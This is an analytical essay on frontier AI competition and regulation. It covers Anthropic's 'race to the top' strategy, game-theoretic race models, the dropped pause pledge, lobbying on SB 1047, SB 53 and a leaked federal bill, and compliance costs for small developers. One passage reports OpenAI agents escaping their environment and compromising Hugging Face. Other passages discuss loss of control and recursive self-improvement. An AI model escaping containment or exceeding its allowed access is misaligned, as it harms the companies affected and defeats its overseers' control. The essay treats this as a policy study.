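Amodei calls the third claim the "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and spreading them through something like market pressure, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many joined because the company was known for some good practice. He asks these candidates to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was their reason. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

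Amodei doesn't name X, so outsiders can't check the story, but there is some public evidence of copying. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. They were also under pressure from the British government, which had asked AI companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit.

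More recent evidence is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Companies can evidently copy lower standards as well as higher ones. The institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and had gradually reversed those bans since 2024.

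Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. The leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that isn't leading can still raise standards to some extent, but Anthropic's reasons for not settling for second place are partly political. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes the company's long-standing theory that leading on AI earns it a say in Washington, though he thinks it has lately used that influence badly.

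In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger for this would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the number of racers would fall just when racing was most dangerous. But OpenAI reserved the right to decide which projects qualify, and in September 2026 it and Anthropic were still competing. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Only days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. The same week Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both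 companies, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects caution. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of precaution, not the losers'.

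A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *es*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, and since each team wins one time in *n*, that comes to *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

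*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full precaution if that figure is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams run a 60 percent risk. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen, because each team is only responding sensibly to the others.

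The answer changes when every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team then wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity (*e*). With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 produces 40 percent of full precaution, and a lead of 0.5 or more produces full precaution. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity at 0.5. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

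| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but not always. When skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two.

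Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of the defenders' case, since a clear lead gives a company room to be careful. But a second lab that nearly catches the leader takes that room away, even if the second lab is conscientious. They therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, which in their model would improve safety more than adding another well-meaning competitor.

In the model, fear of rivals' AI can make a lab less careful with its own by increasing its enmity towards those rivals. A lab that expects its rivals to lose control of their AI, or to use it to seize power, will think their victory almost as bad as a disaster, and will give up more of its own precautions to beat them.

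In these terms, OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival was a promise to treat one kind of competitor with almost no enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study another way to lower enmity, in which companies agree beforehand to give away a share of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives half to causes that every team values at 0.8. In their formula, enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as enmity of about 0.28, and a team leading by 0.2 raises its precautions from 40 to 72 percent.

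### What later work changes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. When the losers' systems can also do harm, the race generally becomes more dangerous, because teams that are behind cut more corners and each team is tempted to leave safety to the others. This is a problem for Anthropic's bet, because a leader's caution doesn't prevent an accident at a company that is behind.

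*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Each firm's choice can therefore be sensible even though their combined choices increase the danger. This reasoning is very close to the calculated bet, except that a firm doesn't need to be public-spirited to follow it.

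The same model also gives defenders some support. If one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. But the benefit comes from the commitment to go slowly, and a safety-minded company doesn't make that commitment merely by joining the race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. He models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower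 pace, the others slow only part of the way. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario as assumptions, so none of these percentages is a forecast.

Competitors may also hold back without any rule if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the leader pauses once it gets too far ahead of safety research, and at intermediate risk either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder if the firms can hide what they have built. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that firms may race until disaster if they don't trust each other to stop, even when both would prefer to stop together. It quotes Demis Hassabis and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused.

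There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which paired volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it more when they were behind and less when they were ahead. These findings fit the idea that being ahead lets people be more cautious, and that people copy both good and bad conduct. But they were exploratory, and the data didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everybody.

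### The case for many developers

Almost all of this work treats safety as something developers provide. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society should rely more on resilience, its ability to limit and recover from harm whoever causes it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. If most software depends on two or three companies' models, a flaw those companies miss reaches everyone at once.

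Even a very careful developer can't do much to prevent phishing, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and browser warnings can do more to stop it. Tools that find bugs help attackers, but software companies can run them first and fix the bugs.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a related case for openness in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that strict licensing would give a few companies full access to the most powerful models while everyone else could use only what those companies allowed. With open models, many more people can study the dangers and build defences.

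These arguments are strongest for threats that defenders can counter quickly. A company can patch software in hours, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months, and nobody knows how to recall an AI system that has escaped control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Amodei expects much faster change, and this difference accounts for much of their disagreement about concentration.

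The worry about shared blind spots is harder to answer. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier development. Having more labs wouldn't have prevented that accident, but labs that use different methods are less likely to all have the same weakness. The race to the top partly works against this variety, because labs that copy a competitor's safety technique also copy any hidden flaw in it.

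Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, objected to the Future of Life Institute's ranking on similar grounds. It said that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral had just come last in the ranking, which gave it a reason to complain, but Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard reached much the same view without that incentive.

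Gan offers a different argument for openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the pace set by a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. Still, his result shows that the number of developers is partly separate from how many people have access. Three labs could train all the frontier models and still let thousands of outside researchers examine them closely.

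### The dropped promise and the November statement

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors didn't. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

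The argument for the change was that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could already do.

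In Gan's model, a pause by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, which gives Anthropic's reasoning some support. But the same reasoning weakens the argument for a race to the top. A promise to pause was among the most demanding practices that Anthropic could have asked others to match, and competition led Anthropic to weaken it before it spread. Anthropic needs to explain why it would have so much more influence by leading than by pausing.

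On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The same non-profit had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. According to the new statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbies for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

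The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners for a pause, open-source advocates and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said they were all alarmed by a company that had persuaded itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". This is the licence claim, but people who want AI halted and people who want it accelerated can't agree on what should replace Anthropic's approach, so their joint verdict doesn't favour either few developers or many. The word "quietly" is also doubtful, because Anthropic published its revised policy and the press covered it widely. Max Tegmark signed the statement too, although the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, had given Anthropic the best overall grade in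 its 2025 rankings, albeit only a C+.

Amodei published his essay on pacing twelve days later. He conceded that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" but thought its record validated the strategy. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He still considered a general halt infeasible and undesirable. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, he wrote, "we would stop", a promise that leaves Anthropic alone to decide when that condition has been met.

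## Which laws have the labs asked for, and whom would they bind?

A law can hold a company to a promise it no longer wants to keep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for such a law on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the agency's safety standards. He added that the rules shouldn't burden small start-ups or open-source developers.

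Critics of regulatory capture particularly dislike licensing because it lets the government decide who may compete. New York City capped the number of taxi licences in 1937. Nobody could run a yellow cab without one, so by 2014 a licence could cost more than $1 million. Altman didn't propose a cap, but an agency that relied on the leading labs to write its standards might also have protected them from new competitors.

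OpenAI soon argued for looser rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the labs had to take a position on an actual bill, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

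OpenAI opposed the bill that August in a letter from its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, who argued that Congress should regulate AI safety and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed this bill. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta said the bill would endanger open-source models. Elon Musk supported it, although it might have covered his own lab.

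Some accounts say Anthropic supported SB 1047, and others say it watered the bill down. Its letters partly support both. In July it declined to support the bill as written but offered to support it if lawmakers amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed regulatory office and limit the state's power to punish a company before any harm had happened. Lawmakers accepted many of the changes. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

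The Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (华尔街见闻, 2026) describes a December 2026 post in which Amodei gave his own account. He said he had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral. So he sketched several alternative structures for it, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

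The amendments weakened the bill, because a company with a poor safety plan would have had less to fear until something went badly wrong. But they weakened it for OpenAI and Google too, so they gave Anthropic no obvious advantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave another reason for his mixed feelings. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary policies that requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't covered at all. Such mistakes are much harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy.

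### Disclosure laws in the states

After the veto, Anthropic proposed transparency rules. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) would have required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, certify that they were following them, and summarise their test results for each model. California's SB 53 took a similar approach and also required developers to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that governments could write rules thoughtfully now or reactively later. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed up to the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement.

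New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025, with comparable duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for it but said they would prefer a federal law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei calls the strongest such law in the country. He says Anthropic played a key part in passing it and has also pushed for bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that are stronger than SB 53.

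Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to pass a ten-year ban on all state regulation of AI. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times* in June 2025, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have spared Anthropic from complying with state AI laws, so his opposition counts against the idea that the company simply wants to avoid regulation.

### The proposals of June 2026

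By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed banks and governments. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design.

Amodei proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks:

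- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Quartz (2026) reported thresholds for computation, revenue and research spending, which would confine the duties to large developers.

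Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics, or to help a competitor whose owner is a friend of the president. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it hadn't specified. Letting officials block models only for four risks would help, because they would have to connect any objection to one of them.

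Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

OpenAI and Google published their own federal blueprints. OpenAI's asks for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence, but leaves out the early steps. For example, someone has to write an audit standard before anyone can audit against it. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards led by the United States. Those could bind foreign labs as well as American ones, but only if other governments adopted them, and governments usually take years to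 agree on standards.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, noted that the findings section is empty, several penalties are blank and the 37 pages never mention Anthropic. But an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said that it represented the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

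Under the draft, a lab would hire an outside evaluator to assess its models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To stop the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The court could act only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If an evaluator found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but nobody knew of anyone trying, the lab could argue that the danger was real but not imminent. The model might stay on sale during the dispute.

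The draft also left labs a lot of discretion. They could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators had to register with Commerce but could certify their own competence. Hashim pointed out that Commerce would have no power to set standards for them or to define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

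Its effect on state law caused even more anger. The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of the legislation Anthropic had helped to pass in California, New York and Illinois. States would also have lost any power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, though their laws on child safety and civil rights would have survived. Only a new act of Congress could have tightened the federal rules, because Commerce would have had no power to do so.

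Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would override many state laws, but the FRONTIER Act sets requirements for evaluators and would make it easier to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it would require the court to consider how a suspension might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a frontier model than it is under existing law. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and automated AI research.

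### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He conceded that the language on state law needed revision, and wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down.

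He defended the courts' role in blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and someone should guard it against abuse, but that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared it to the emergency orders that courts can issue against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that this was already happening informally, as with Anthropic's own Fable 5, and that a formal power with a quick right of challenge would be better. That design seems better because it lets the lab contest a bad decision without delaying everyone else's protection until a judge rules.

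Cimino's defence of the damage threshold was weaker. He said that Anthropic had taken it from California law, and the numbers do come from there. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and plan for. The leaked draft used them to set when the government may step in, and also required the danger to be imminent. A threshold that works well for planning may be far too high for deciding when the government can stop a company.

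In December, Amodei went further and took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text to look like a complete bill and writing the part on state law too broadly. He said he had never read it, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious one, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to members of Congress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he thought the team had gone beyond what he intended.

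This account is hard to reconcile with the October statement in which the spokesperson called the text a bill and urged Congress to act on its policies. Amodei may well not have read it, but congressional staff had no way to know that, and a draft from a leading lab can shape a negotiation whether or not its chief executive has read it. One critic on X asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law at all. Companies in many industries offer draft language to legislators, so Anthropic did nothing unusual, but this is also one of the ordinary ways regulatory capture happens.

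### Five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block internal training and use as well as public release.
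3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to develop the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

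He paired these with strict controls on chip exports to China, so that Chinese labs wouldn't catch up while American ones slowed down.

The principles are much stricter than the October draft, and on some points they return to what Amodei had asked for in June.

| | June essay | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom the lab may choose and pay | Government agencies, or bodies they license |
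| Who can block a model | The government | A federal court, if Commerce proves its case | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| What they can block | Release | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Industry-wide limit on pace | No | No | Yes |

Cimino had said in October that the ideas about pacing were too new for Anthropic to know whether they could become legislative text, which explains why the draft left them out. The draft also had no licensed testers, but the June essay had already described them, so the same reason doesn't explain that omission.

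Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to legislate on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. A company takes little risk by proposing strict rules that a president will probably veto.

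### Campaign money

AI companies and their owners have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single set of light federal rules in place of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state races through its own groups.

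Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, run the group. Anthropic's contributions have reportedly reached $40 million. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that Amodei described this spending as a counterweight to Leading the Future.

The funds on the other side are several times larger. Brockman's support for Leading the Future seems inconsistent with OpenAI's public calls for standards, although he gave the money personally. Anthropic's spending shows that it is willing to spend money to support regulation, but a company might do that whether it was sincere or hoped to burden its rivals.

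### Strict rules or weak rules?

A company can profit from regulation in two ways. It can seek strict rules that keep rivals out, like the cap on the number of taxis in New York, or weak rules that limit further regulation, such as a federal law that requires little and bars states from requiring more.

For the industry as a whole, the record better fits a preference for weak rules than for strict ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if they wanted strict laws to crush small competitors, since they could afford to comply more easily than anyone. Altman's request for licences is the best evidence on the other side, but within two years he was warning against requiring government approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones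 that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Lobbying could explain this, or cautious legislators may have copied existing practice because they didn't know what else would work.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and paid to elect candidates who favour regulation, which a company that only wanted weak rules would be unlikely to do. It also proposed exemptions for small developers, which fits poorly with a plan to crush start-ups. The October draft is the clearest evidence that it sought weak rules, but Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. If so, it acted out of self-interest, but more from fear of the government than from any plan against competitors.

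Weak rules can also raise rivals' costs. Anthropic was publishing a safety policy and test results before California required either, so it had to change very little to comply with SB 53, while a large competitor that had published less had more work to do. This may be good policy, because a law often spreads the habits of the more careful firms. But a careful firm gives up almost nothing by supporting such a law, so its support is weak evidence about its motives.

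Support for a rule is better evidence when the rule would force the company to change its own conduct. The November principles would force such a change, because they would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model and would limit how quickly it could improve the next one. But they are only principles, and the June essay also looked strict until Anthropic's staff turned it into a bill. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets out conditions that a new draft could meet. Under them, the government would approve every private evaluator, keep the authority to act when private checks fail, and override state law only within the narrow area that a strong federal law covers. If Anthropic brings the new Congress a draft that meets these conditions and keeps the government's power to block training, it will be much harder to argue that the company wants weak rules.

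## What do safety rules cost small developers and open models?

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on the size of the company. A café spends about as much on writing a hygiene manual as a restaurant chain does, and a model with a thousand customers needs roughly the same tests as one with a hundred million.

Suppose a new duty costs every developer $2 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20 percent of it on the duty, which may be more than its profit. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 percent. Anthropic, whose revenue is reportedly running at $65 billion a year, would spend about 0.003 percent.

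Now suppose the law exempts every firm with revenue of $500 million or less. The start-up pays nothing, which deals with the worst of the problem, but a firm that grows past $500 million owes the full $2 million. If it keeps ten cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $20 million in further sales to cover the duty, so it would make more profit at $499 million than at $510 million. A company that doubles its revenue in a year would pass through that $20 million range in about two weeks and hardly notice. If the duty cost $50 million, though, the range would run from $500 million to about $1 billion.

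Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry about such a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53. Companies might train models just under the law's computing limit, or arrange their business to stay below its revenue limit. Splitting up the business wouldn't help much, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. It would be easier to stay under the computing limit by stopping a training run slightly early.

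### Where the lines are

Most of these laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. American laws usually set it at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to *SB 53 FAQs*, experts estimate that a training run of that size costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, so most start-ups already fall below the threshold.

Lawmakers then add a test based on money. SB 1047 used the cost of training the model. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar test, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version uses the developer's revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as SB 53. That exempts more firms because, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) points out, most AI developers don't have significant revenue yet. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya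 Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A lab like that could train a very powerful model and still avoid the full duties. The revenue threshold therefore burdens well-funded challengers less than the regulatory capture accusation would suggest, but it leaves a gap in the safety rules.

SB 53 partly fills this gap with a lower tier for developers that exceed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists what they must publish with each new model: mainly a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and formats the model handles, and its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state has little power to enforce these duties because it can seek penalties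 only from large developers, according to IAPP's *CA’s SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

The European Union sets no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. CSIS compares the EU's thresholds with the American ones and counts the models above each, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026.

| Law | Training computation | Money test | Reach on public estimates |
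|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ | Model cost over $100 million | Up to three models |
| SB 53, full duties | Over 10²⁶ | Developer earns over $500 million | Three models from two firms |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Developer earns over $500 million | The same three models |
| EU, basic duties | At least 10²³ | None | No good count |
| EU, strictest duties | At least 10²⁵, or chosen by the EU's AI Office | None | About 18 models |

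The two firms are OpenAI and xAI. That count is almost certainly too low, because Anthropic and Google don't publish how much computation they use, and Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. Brookings says the law applies to "a handful of actors", which seems about right.

Penalties can also favour large developers. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million as the bill went through the legislature. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, but about 0.0015 percent for Anthropic. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones, so developers that spent more on training could have been fined more.

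### What compliance costs

There are hardly any good estimates of what AI safety laws cost. The most relevant is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of the strictest version of the EU's rules then under discussion. For models using between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, it was 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in the model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million on a $100 million project. The Future Society wanted tougher rules, and the EU later adopted a different text. But even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be about 4 percent of the investment at most.

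Official estimates may well be too low. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* examined a different Californian rule, on risk assessments under the state's privacy law. The state estimated that compliance would take a company 120 hours in the first year. When AEI prompted chatbots to act as compliance officers, the estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence that the state was wrong. At $200 an hour, 580 hours would cost $116,000, which would matter to a ten-person start-up but not to a frontier lab.

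Developers were doing some of this work before the laws passed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies, including smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic, so smaller firms can evidently write one. Testing a model properly for dangerous biological knowledge is harder, and hiring outsiders to check the work costs still more. Illinois now requires outside evaluation, while California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills.

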